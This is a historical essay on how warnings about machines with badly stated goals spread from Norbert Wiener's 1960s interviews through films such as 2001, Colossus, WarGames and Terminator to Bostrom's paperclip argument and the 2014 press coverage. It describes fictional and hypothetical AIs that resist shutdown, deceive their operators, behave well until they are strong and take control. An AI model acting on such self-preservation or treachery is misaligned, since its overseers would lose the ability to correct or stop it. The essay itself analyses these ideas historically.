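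Samuel gave Burck a fuller version of his argument for *Fortune*'s October 1964 article. He conceded that programs would one day change their own rules, change how they changed them, and design more powerful machines. But he said a person would first have to show the machine how to do each of these things, and he thought that instructing a machine to be intelligent took more understanding than the machine needed to perform. Human understanding would therefore have to stay ahead of the machine, and human control would grow as that understanding grew. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

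Samuel's argument is a good reply to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Unlike a slave, who has wishes of his own before anyone buys him, a program has no purposes until somebody writes them, so it has no natural grievance against its owner. Samuel and Wiener also disagreed directly about originality, although part of that dispute was over what the word meant. Wiener called a tactic original if its programmer had not foreseen it, while Samuel considered the same tactic a consequence of the learning routine he had written.

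Samuel's reply does not deal with the war game. He granted that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's, and trading 60 cities for 40 missile bases is that sort of intention. The designers put in the points that led to the attack, so Samuel's maxim holds, but the cities are still lost. His explanation of his own defeats at checkers also supports Wiener. He told Burck that the program beat him only because it could do in a few seconds a detailed analysis that would take a person years. That hardly matters in checkers, but an officer with three minutes to approve a plan would have no time to check such an analysis.

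Samuel could fairly have said that a better rule, or a person in charge of the button, would solve the problem, and Wiener would have agreed. They differed over how well people understand what they have asked a machine to do. Samuel believed that anyone who built a clever machine would gain that understanding by building it. His experience with checkers supported this, but checkers, unlike war, has an exact definition of victory that every player accepts.

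### Thirty-four questions

U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, appeared on 24 February 1964 in a long feature on the future of computers. Wiener died the following month. Just before the interview, the feature quoted Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT. Fano treated the computer as an obedient machine, comparing it to a knife, which is useful at the table and dangerous in irresponsible hands. The magazine then introduced Wiener by asking about the danger of thinking machines "taking over from man himself".

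The interviewer put 34 questions, which sort by subject roughly as follows.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What computers can do, or soon will | 12 | What a learning machine is |
| Automation and jobs | 8 | Whether it is too late to halt automation |
| War | 4 | Whether military decisions now require computers |
| How well people use computers | 4 | Whether people use them intelligently today |
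| Machines taking over | 2 | Whether robots ruling the earth is science fiction |
| Soviet computing | 2 | How much emphasis the Soviets place on computers |
| Other | 2 | Whether the coming machines should frighten people |

Some questions could go in more than one row. The war row includes a question about machines declaring war and dooming mankind, and counting it under takeover instead would bring the takeover questions to three. The interviewer still spent far more time on jobs than on takeover, although the magazine's introduction and the opening question were both about takeover.

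The interest in jobs was reasonable. According to Hong, American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Wiener had been warning about unemployment for years. Around 1950 he gave a dinner of managers in Manhattan what Time called his "standard warning" that automatic factories might displace workers faster than society could provide for them. An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, assured the same diners that his firm had not created a Frankenstein. In 1964 Wiener told the interviewer that machines would take many more jobs, and that society would have to stop valuing a man by the job he did.

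When asked whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said the danger was definitely there and that it came from people's "intellectual laziness". He returned to this in at least three later answers, complaining about gadget worship and owners who would rather not make decisions. If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He considered robots taking over the earth to be science fiction unless people chose to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his nickname for the machine. He estimated that people were using computers intelligently in 10% of cases.

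Wiener raised the problem of a faulty scoring rule only near the end of the interview, when asked whether it was necessary to use computers for military decisions. He said he had no doubt that people were already treating the decision to push the button as a problem for learning machines. He warned that they had better make sure the criterion of victory was what they really wanted, "and not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise they could build a computer that would "win the war technically and destroy everything".

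Wiener developed the point in his next two answers. He said nobody had the experience to be an expert in atomic war, so the people programming war games had to invent artificial measures of success, which were likely to be wrong. Like the magic in old stories, an automaton might give people what they asked for but would not tell them what to ask for. He wanted a system that would instead show the consequences of pushing the button in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to push it.

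The interviewer then asked whether Wiener meant that machines could "declare war and doom all mankind". "If we let them," he replied, adding that they would do so only if people created a setup for it. He had been describing a machine with the wrong definition of winning, but the interviewer asked about one that starts wars. Wiener discussed machines that follow instructions literally in three consecutive answers out of 34, all on the last of the interview's three pages. A little earlier, he briefly returned to the bottle factory, describing one that can produce more than the whole market will buy, but he left out the faulty instruction and used the example to make a point about competition.

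The interviewer worried mainly about machines outgrowing people, while Wiener worried mainly about people who stop thinking and then ask for the wrong thing. Wiener's two concerns are connected, because a bad criterion for the machine does limited harm if somebody competent checks each result before acting on it, and an owner who checks nothing may avoid harm if the criterion happens to be right. U.S. News & World Report said a good deal about people's laziness but very little about the criterion.

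### Fortune's three fears

Eight months later *Fortune* took up the same subject at greater length. Burck's opening treated the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as one fear, whereas Wiener had used the apprentice more specifically, to describe a servant that keeps obeying while its master searches for the spell to stop it. Burck then reduced the public's fears to three, none of which was a machine with a badly stated goal. Computers might cause intolerable unemployment, they might become so intelligent that people would find themselves in a humiliating second place, or their neat, clean answers might tempt people to stop making important decisions, including moral ones. The third fear is close to Wiener's complaint about laziness.

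Burck wrote that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, the fear of handing decisions to them would become academic, because their judgements would be superior too. Wiener's war machine is a counterexample. It could be better than any general at the game it was given and still make a catastrophic decision, because it would use all its skill to win points. Burck did say brainpower "broadly defined", and he may have meant to include wisdom about what is worth wanting. If so, he was right, but only about a machine that nobody in 1964 knew how to build.

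The psychologist Ulric Neisser came nearer to Wiener's point. He told Burck's readers that human thought serves many motives at once, even when people believe they are concentrating on one thing, while a program works only on its assigned problem. He argued that there would be no more reason to fear machines than people if machines thought as people do, but that computer intelligence was "shallowly motivated". This did not matter in technical work, where success is simple to define, but it mattered a great deal in decisions about society, where the standards are as subtle and varied as human motives.

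Neisser had first published the argument in *Science* in January 1963. The original passage, which Hong quotes, mentions only social decisions. The version in *Fortune* adds business, economic, military, moral and government decisions. Whether Neisser or Burck added them, the longer list suits a magazine for executives.

Neisser's machine is almost the reverse of Frankenstein's monster, because its trouble is that it does not resemble a person. A general ordered to win a war also wants his own children to survive it, without being told to, whereas a computer has only its orders. Neisser thought a computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated. His machine therefore fails because it is too rigid, while Wiener's learning machine fails because it is inventive enough to find a way of winning that its programmers never considered.

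Burck also described an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the Seattle psychologist Arthur L. Kobler. One of their examples was a computer that plots a new highway's route from physical factors alone and so may fail to account for how ugly the road will be. They also worried that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. These examples illustrate both parts of Wiener's argument, the incomplete criterion and the lack of time. Johnson and Kobler presented them as misuses of the computer, and Burck classified them under the fear of handing over decisions.

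Burck thought the warnings contained a valid point but were one-sided, drawn "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". He argued that businesses owned most computers, and that clever competitors would soon punish any firm that let a machine make its decisions. This is a fair answer to Wiener's bottle factory example, since the owner goes bankrupt and other owners learn from the mistake, but it doesn't address the war game, where Wiener's concern was that gaining the experience would be disastrous. Burck also argued that computers compel people to formulate their problems more intelligently and thoroughly. They do compel people to be exact, but an exact rule, such as one that awards ten points for a missile base, can still be the wrong rule.

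## Film computers and 1980s security policy

Filmmakers used the idea of a machine with a badly stated goal more readily than the magazines had. Computers in earlier films and television shows had mostly been tools. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on computers in film and television, describes plots in which people feed them false information or put them to a new use. In *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a naval computer meant to calculate missile paths predicts roulette results. In *The Fat Spy* (1966), petty criminals use a data-processing computer to look for the fountain of youth. These "electronic brains" could be sarcastic or condescending, but the greedy characters were the people using them.

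The machine has a larger role in five films released between 1968 and 1991. The table groups their machines by the three accounts, though neither HAL nor Colossus fits any of them exactly.

| Film | Machine | Assigned job | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000 | Run a spacecraft and keep its real mission secret | Literal, with a fear of being switched off |
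| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Colossus | Prevent war | Literal, becoming ambitious |
| *WarGames* (1983) | WOPR, also called Joshua | Play and win simulated nuclear wars | Literal |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet | Run American defences | Ambitious |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | The robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger | Kill one person, then protect another | Obedient |

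### HAL and Colossus

HAL runs a ship bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault that the two waking astronauts cannot find, and they agree to disconnect HAL if it proves wrong. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips. It kills one of them, then three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave Bowman, back on board. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells him. A literal-minded machine would give this reason, since the astronauts are in the way of its job. But when Bowman gets in and starts pulling out its memory, HAL says it is afraid and can feel its mind going.

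The film never settles which of these motives came first. Its one clue is a recorded briefing that plays after HAL has shut down and reveals that HAL knew the mission's purpose while Bowman did not. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name is more explicit, and The Register's *2001* (2018) recommends it to anyone who wonders why HAL turns homicidal. In the novel, people built HAL to give accurate information and then ordered it to deceive the crew. The conflict unbalances it, and disconnection seems like death to it. Clarke's HAL is a victim of two instructions that nobody had checked against each other, and it also wants to live. Someone who saw only the film could easily remember HAL's fear without noticing the conflicting instructions.

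In *Colossus*, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles so that human panic cannot start a war, and seals the computer inside a mountain so that no enemy can reach it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. When technicians secretly try to disarm the warheads, Colossus detonates two of them in their silos. At the end, it tells the world that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war" and that "this object is attained."

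Wiener could have used that speech to illustrate a machine that takes its instructions literally. The designers asked for peace and got it, but did not think to ask for freedom as well. Everything Colossus does to protect itself also protects the peace, because a disconnected Colossus could not prevent a war. Although the plot fits this reading, other lines in the speech sound like a dictator's. Colossus promises to end famine and disease, tells people that being ruled by it will hurt their pride less than being ruled by one another, and predicts that they will come to love it. A machine whose only goal was to prevent war would have little use for love, unless it made order easier to keep.

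### Shakey in *Life*

Later in 1970, after *Colossus* was released, *Life* magazine reported that scientists were already worried about such a machine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a visit to the Stanford Research Institute, where engineers had built a wheeled robot with a camera on top, whose name they spelled Shakey. A scientist typed an order to push a block off a platform. In Darrach's telling, Shakey rolled down a corridor, looked into rooms until it found the block, fetched a ramp, pushed it against the platform, drove up and pushed the block off.

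Darrach made fun of television robots and noted that Shakey had "no death-ray eyes". The danger he described was dependence. Governments and companies would hand the economy, military planning and even diplomacy to computers, with no guarantee that the computers would consider people's interests unless somebody built that in. Programmers could add a check that tested each decision for its value to human beings, but a machine able to write its own programs could write one that cancelled the check. Darrach wrote that there "need be no question of computer malice". A computer running the economy or the nuclear defences might destroy society simply by rating its own efficiency above its ethical obligation.

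This is close to the literal account, and it reached a mass audience. Most of the ideas came from Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT. He had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, according to the Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*. When Darrach asked why people couldn't unplug the machine, Minsky reportedly answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. But *Life* also quoted him as saying that people would survive at the computers' "sufferance", and that if they were lucky the computers might "decide to keep us as pets". The magazine used the remarks about malice and pets as headings in large type. The remark about pets can be understood without explanation, and it suggests a machine that treats people according to its whims, as a master might.

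Minsky may not have said some of what Darrach's article attributes to him. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected reasons to distrust the article. Its best-known quotation is a prediction, attributed to Minsky, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within "three to eight years". Minsky immediately denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that his team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

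Minsky and Raphael had good reason to disown an embarrassing article. Minsky had also been optimistic, writing in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But a generation is much longer than eight years, and Darrach made checkable mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". He thought Shakey could roam the moon for months with the right equipment, while the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach's story of the block and the ramp is more believable. SRI's own account, *Shakey the Robot*, says the robot could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects, though that doesn't mean Darrach saw it happen.

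Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Without it, nobody can tell whether he also denied the remarks about pets and about switching the machine off. The article is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though it is good evidence of what *Life* told its readers about the goals of machines in 1970.

### From *WarGames* to *Terminator 2*

*WarGames* came closer to Wiener's 1960 lecture than any of the other films. It begins with a test in which 22% of American missile crews fail to turn their launch keys. An official proposes to "take the men out of the loop" and hand the job to WOPR, a computer that has repeatedly fought the Third World War as a game and learned from each result. David Lightman, a Seattle teenager looking for unreleased video games, gets into WOPR by telephone with a secret password its designer left behind. He picks a game called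 Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. He soon quits, and WOPR keeps playing. It tells him that its primary goal is "To win the game," and when he asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is.

WOPR, the military computer in *WarGames* (1983), is playing a war game and has no grudge or wish to rule. As part of the game, it displays a false Soviet strike to officers at NORAD, the command that defends North America against air and missile attack. When they decline to fire back, it starts searching for the launch codes itself. The officers cannot switch it off, because a shutdown would signal to the missile silos that an attack had destroyed NORAD, and they would launch.

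The ending of *WarGames* is more hopeful than Wiener's argument allows. Lightman gets WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that good players always draw. WOPR then simulates every nuclear war in its repertoire, finds no winner and stops. "The only winning move is not to play," it says, in a line that The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* (2019) calls the film's most memorable. This works only because WOPR had a sound scoring rule, which counted the destruction of both sides as a win for nobody. A machine that earned ten points for each missile base and lost one for each city would have found many wins in the same number of games.

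In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted a new network of defence computers to run everything. The network reached a new order of intelligence, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The film doesn't explore whether the network's instructions were badly drafted, though a defence system that counts everyone as a threat might have had too broad a definition of the enemy. *Terminator 2* gives the network, Skynet, the plainer motive of self-preservation, unconnected to any assigned goal. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to pull the plug. It fires its missiles at Russia because the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home.

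The robot that gave both films their name, by contrast, pursues goals that others set for it. In the first film, Skynet sends it back in time to kill Sarah Connor, and that is its only goal. The soldier says it feels no pity, remorse or fear and will never stop, a description that fits a tool built to finish its task. In the second film, the human resistance has captured an identical model and reprogrammed it to protect Sarah's son John. It must also do whatever John tells it, which he tests by having it stand on one foot. He then makes it promise not to kill anyone. At the next gate, in a moment played for laughs, it obeys him literally by shooting a guard in the legs and reporting, "He'll live."

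### Why the Terminator became the shorthand

Journalists who wanted to illustrate a bad goal could use *WarGames*, *Colossus* or, if they had read the book, *2001*. In later coverage they more often used the Terminator. Ticket sales explain only part of this. Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* gives *WarGames* a worldwide gross of over $125 million, which is more than the first *Terminator* earned. But *Terminator 2* was far bigger than either, and new films in the series came out in cinemas until 2019, while *Colossus* had no sequel and *WarGames* had one, released straight to video.

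The Terminator also has a face, whereas HAL is a red lens, Colossus a bank of machinery and WOPR a large box with lights on it. A metal skeleton with glowing eyes and a gun is recognizable even in a tiny picture, and an editor can print it beside any article about AI without a caption. The story can be summarized in five words, "the machines turn on us", while a summary of *WarGames* has to explain the computer's goal, the simulation and why the computer can't tell the simulation from a real war. The robot is a weapon as well, which made it the obvious comparison once people began to argue about autonomous weapons.

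Curtin's explanation in *Apocalypse Delayed*, an open-textbook chapter about *Terminator 2*, is exaggeration. In the film, one robot protects a child and another tries to kill him, so viewers might have concluded that a machine is as good or bad as its mission. Curtin argues that most of them remembered the apocalypse instead. The chapter has no figures on what viewers remembered, so this is an impression, like the explanations based on the robot's face and the simple plot. It does fit Entman's point that familiar symbols make an idea memorable. The shorthand also slightly misrepresents the story, because the skeleton in the picture is the obedient machine, and Skynet, which has the ambitions, has no face in either of the first two films.

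### Reagan's question

*WarGames* is the film that most plausibly changed government policy. It opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next day at Camp David. The viewing is well documented, and The War Zone's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* (2019) points readers to the Reagan Library's list of films the president saw.

The account of what Reagan did next comes mainly from Kaplan (2016), a journalist who told the story in the *New York Times* and in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. According to MEL Magazine's oral history of the film, which takes its version from the book, Reagan put down his index cards at a White House meeting on 8 June and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could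 something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out, and a week later he told the president that "the problem is much worse than you think".

In Reagan's question about the film, as Kaplan quotes it, "something like this" could mean a boy breaking into NORAD or a computer trying to start a war by itself. Kaplan follows the quotation with his own explanation, that Reagan wanted to know whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* puts that explanation inside the quotation marks, as if Reagan had said it. Kaplan's reading is probably right, given what the government did afterwards.

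Vessey's exact words are also the least certain part of the story. In the opening of the *Times* article, which appears in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), Kaplan explained that he had drawn on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. He was writing nearly 33 years after the meeting. In a 1991 biography, the reporter Lou Cannon had already described Reagan retelling the plot at a White House meeting, so Kaplan did not invent the scene. But Vessey's line is so neat that it may well have been polished over three decades. If he did say it, it suggests that somebody in the government already knew about the problem, and that the film only led the president to ask.

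### The directive

Kaplan traces a series of memos and studies from Reagan's question to a presidential order signed 15 months later, National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The CIA's copy of a White House draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

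According to the note, adding computers to a telecommunications policy "significantly changes the scope" of the directive. One would expect that change if the president had just asked about computers, but the note mentions neither the film nor his question. It also suggests another possible reason. The draft gave the NSA new powers to examine other agencies' systems, and the CIA official who wrote the note called the NSA's role controversial. The NSA may have wanted those powers anyway and found the summer of 1983 a good time to ask for them. Both explanations could be true. A memo from that June or July ordering the review and giving a reason would be better evidence than later interviews.

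Reagan signed the final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It warned that government computers were highly vulnerable to interception and "unauthorized electronic access". It said that foreign nations used these methods extensively and that terrorist groups and criminals could use them too. The policy made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems, under the secretary of defence, and set up a steering group of cabinet members to oversee the work. It required the NSA to tell the head of an agency before monitoring that agency's systems, a condition missing from the 1983 draft.

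The 1984 directive NSDD-145 defined security as protection against exploitation by an adversary, including the physical protection of equipment. Its objectives, its definitions and the duties it gave each agency all concern intruders and spies. The released text does not mention teenagers, use the word "hacker" or discuss a computer that acts on a wrong goal. By the directive's definition, WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, was a system to defend, and its only fault was that the teenager David Lightman could break in. The government withheld at least one paragraph, which could in principle deal with something else.

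### Congress and the teenage hacker

Members of Congress were more interested in the teenage hacker in *WarGames* than in the film's computer. New America reports that hearings on hacking legislation included clips from the film. A real case also drew attention to hacking. In the summer of 1983, the press discovered the 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee who had used home computers and telephone lines to get into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Reporters often compared the group to the film, but its story would have drawn attention to hacking anyway.

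The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on an earlier computer-crime bill, held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The film therefore cannot have put computer crime on Congress's agenda, but it could give legislators a vivid example that their constituents had already seen.

The House Judiciary Committee's report on the 1984 bill, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* (1984), described *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial numbers automatically and gain access to other machines. In the film, Lightman has his computer call every number in a California town until other computers answer. An encyclopedia entry on the law, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, quotes the report's warning about "hackers" able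 to "trespass into both private and public computer systems". The committee conceded that nobody could measure the amount of computer crime, but was sure the problem was substantial.

The report is the clearest link between the film and a law, because legislators wrote it at the time and named the film. The link is fairly narrow, since they praised the accuracy of the dialling but not of the computer that mistakes a game for a war. Congress passed a version of the bill that October as part of a larger crime act. The new law made it an offence for a person to use a computer without authorisation to obtain secret information or financial records, or to interfere with a government machine.

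The filmmakers behind *WarGames* told MEL Magazine that General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, liked the film's message that humans should stay in the loop. This is a recollection from people with an interest in the film's reputation, and it describes one officer's opinion rather than an order. NORAD also had a better reason than the film to think about human control. In November 1979, a training exercise had got into its live warning system, and its screens showed a Soviet missile attack for several minutes.

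If an authorised NORAD officer had started the game Global Thermonuclear War instead of Lightman, WOPR would have played the same way and searched for the same launch codes, but there would have been no intruder to keep out under the directive or prosecute under the new law.

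## From Deep Blue to the superintelligence warnings, 1997 to 2015

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, IBM's press room had space for 90 people, but more than 300 journalists eventually got accreditation. They generally presented the match as man against machine, with Kasparov defending humanity's honour.

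*IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (Weber, 1997), the *New York Times* report of the final game, described Kasparov's attempt to exploit the computer's "aversion" to being behind in pieces. One of Kasparov's advisers told Weber that the computer "doesn't like to play in an unbalanced position". Like the checkers programs Wiener had written about, Deep Blue gave each position a numerical score, and these dislikes were low scores. A position with a missing knight, for example, usually scored badly. Of the two players, only Kasparov had feelings about the match. He said, "When I see something that is well beyond my understanding, I'm afraid."

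Saletan (1997) collected 20 reactions to Kasparov's match against Deep Blue for the online magazine *Slate*. *Newsweek* had put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". The *New York Times* wrote admiringly of an opponent that "never agonized, was never tired, never showed joy or disappointment", a description that reminded Saletan of the Terminator. The *Los Angeles Times* used the phrase "In the End, Still a Pawn", arguing that people had built and programmed the winner. Saletan noted that IBM had promoted this interpretation from the first day because it did not want to look like the villain.

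Saletan chose the reactions to entertain, so his list doesn't show how common each one was. But none of the 20 describes Deep Blue as wanting anything. Even the crudest, that computers are conquering us, was about machines taking over human tasks. Lee had found a similar unease in 1963, when people felt inferior to a machine that could think. A columnist in the Denver weekly Westword gave a familiar dismissive reply, writing that the computer had "all the actual smarts of a junk-heap car".

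Some commentators did discuss goals, arguing that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it could not go beyond its assigned task. Kasparov could decide that the last game was no longer worth playing and walk out, while the computer had no notion that chess was only a game. This limitation did no harm in chess, because checkmate was exactly what IBM's engineers wanted.

### Joy's essay and the Asilomar meeting

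Three years later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long warning in *Wired* magazine under the title "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) because each might produce things that could copy themselves. One accident or one malicious person could then do enormous damage. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

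Joy reprinted a passage on intelligent machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski expected people to rely more and more on machines that made better decisions than they did, until switching the machines off would be suicidal. He thought this would happen without machines seizing power or people handing it over on purpose. Minsky had reportedly told *Life* much the same in 1970. Joy also discussed a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that robots would outcompete people as one species displaces another. Neither scenario depends on machines resenting people or on a badly stated goal.

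In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, gathered a panel of researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss such fears. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) brought the meeting to the public that July. Its main photograph, captioned "Servant now, master later?", showed a robot that could find a socket and recharge itself.

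The article under the photograph was much calmer. The researchers "generally discounted" the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence and thought that a machine like HAL was a long way off. They were more worried about criminals using AI to impersonate people, about lost jobs, and about robots that could kill without a person making the decision. One participant, Tom Mitchell, left wanting to speak out about how much data computers collect on people's private lives. Most of these dangers come from people misusing machines that follow instructions, or from machines replacing workers.

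*The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, compared the article to "a bad science fiction story". In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about runaway machine intelligence and large-scale loss of control, the opposite of what the article's headline implied. They suggested that researchers explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. The panel was not unanimous, however. According to the blog post, one member, David McAllester, thought that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades.

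Some of these researchers later changed their minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had found warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

### Why a paperclip machine would resist being switched off

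The most influential outside warning came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal, including a trivial one. Greater intelligence would make the machine better at reaching its goal but would not improve the goal itself. He also argued that capable machines with very different goals would take many of the same intermediate steps, an idea he called instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

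In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it makes a million a day, and its owners plan to switch it off for good in five days. It will make five million if it lets them, but 365 million in a year if it stops them. A machine that ranks plans only by the number of paperclips will rank stopping them higher, without any fear of death, and the ranking would be the same if the product were vaccines.

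The same argument applies to gaining resources. More steel, electricity, money and computing power would let the machine make more paperclips, and so would getting rid of anyone who might interfere. In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer (2017) summarised the ending for a magazine audience: when the ordinary raw materials run out, the machine uses whatever atoms are in reach, including those in human bodies, then turns the earth and later parts of space into paperclip factories.

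Bostrom argued that asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not solve the problem. A machine told to make at least a million could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so if it had no other goal, it might go on making spares and building better counting equipment for ever. Testing the machine first might not help either, because of what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. A machine that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, because its owners would otherwise switch it off, and would stop cooperating once they could no longer do that.

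On film, all of this would look like greed, treachery and a will to live, but the argument is about a machine that takes its goal literally. If the owners offered to replace the paperclip machine with one that made twice as many paperclips, it should agree, provided it believed them, since its own survival was only a way of getting paperclips. Skynet in *Terminator 2* would refuse, because for Skynet survival is an end in itself.

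The argument applies only to a machine that knows it can be switched off, can predict what would follow, and can compare plans over a long period. Deep Blue could do none of this. It examined 200 million positions a second, but they were all chess positions, and no chess move could have stopped an engineer from switching it off. The robot in the *New York Times* photograph did keep itself running, but only because people had programmed it to look for sockets. Bostrom was writing about machines that nobody had built, and a critic could reasonably doubt that future machines would pursue a single goal so relentlessly.

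### How the warnings reached a mass audience

The first of the famous warnings appeared in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014, about two months before the book. It was an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014), three physicists and one AI researcher, Stuart Russell. They used the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer, as an occasion to argue that intelligent machines were a serious subject. They wrote that dismissing the idea as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

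They imagined a technology that could outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons people could not understand. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". They did not explain why a machine would do any of these things. Readers could assume the cause was a badly stated goal or a lust for power, and the Depp film made the second easier to imagine.

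Other outlets soon changed the meaning of the "worst mistake". UPI's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) correctly reported that the mistake would be to dismiss the threat, but the headline of io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* made AI itself the mistake. The Christian Post's headline did the same, although its article quoted the original sentence in full. The original article mentioned Apple's voice assistant only in passing, but TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* made it the future ruler and illustrated it with Cortana, a character from the video game *Halo*.

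The entrepreneur Elon Musk read Bostrom's book that summer and recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk answered an audience question by saying that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. Kedmey (2014) took a headline from the same answer, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk compared AI developers to "the guy with the pentagram and the holy water", who is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong.

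Wiener had also used magic to explain the danger, but the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw" has no plans of its own and grants exactly what the father asks for, whereas a demon is a kind of person, with a bad character and a desire to get free. Musk had just recommended a book about machines that carry out their instructions literally, but the image that spread around the world was of a machine with its own ambitions.

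Five weeks later Stephen Hawking gave an interview about the new software that helped him speak. When asked about it, he said that developing full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included the more hopeful view of Rollo Carpenter, who had built a chatbot. City AM's follow-up, *Stephen Hawking*, announced a "robot revolution", which Hawking had not mentioned.

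Hawking described a contest between species, like the one in Joy's essay, in which the loser disappears regardless of what the winner wants. This explanation does not fit any of the three accounts very well. *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, an exploratory study, identified competition as one of the main frames in news about AI.

Stephen Hawking gave a clear version of the literal account in October 2015, while answering questions on Reddit. He wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice, because a superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed about 200 British newspaper articles published since 2007 and dated the remark's appearance in them to 2017. The survey covered articles containing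 the phrase "existential risk", so other articles may have printed the remark sooner. Newspapers had printed his earlier warning about the "end of the human race" within a day of his making it.

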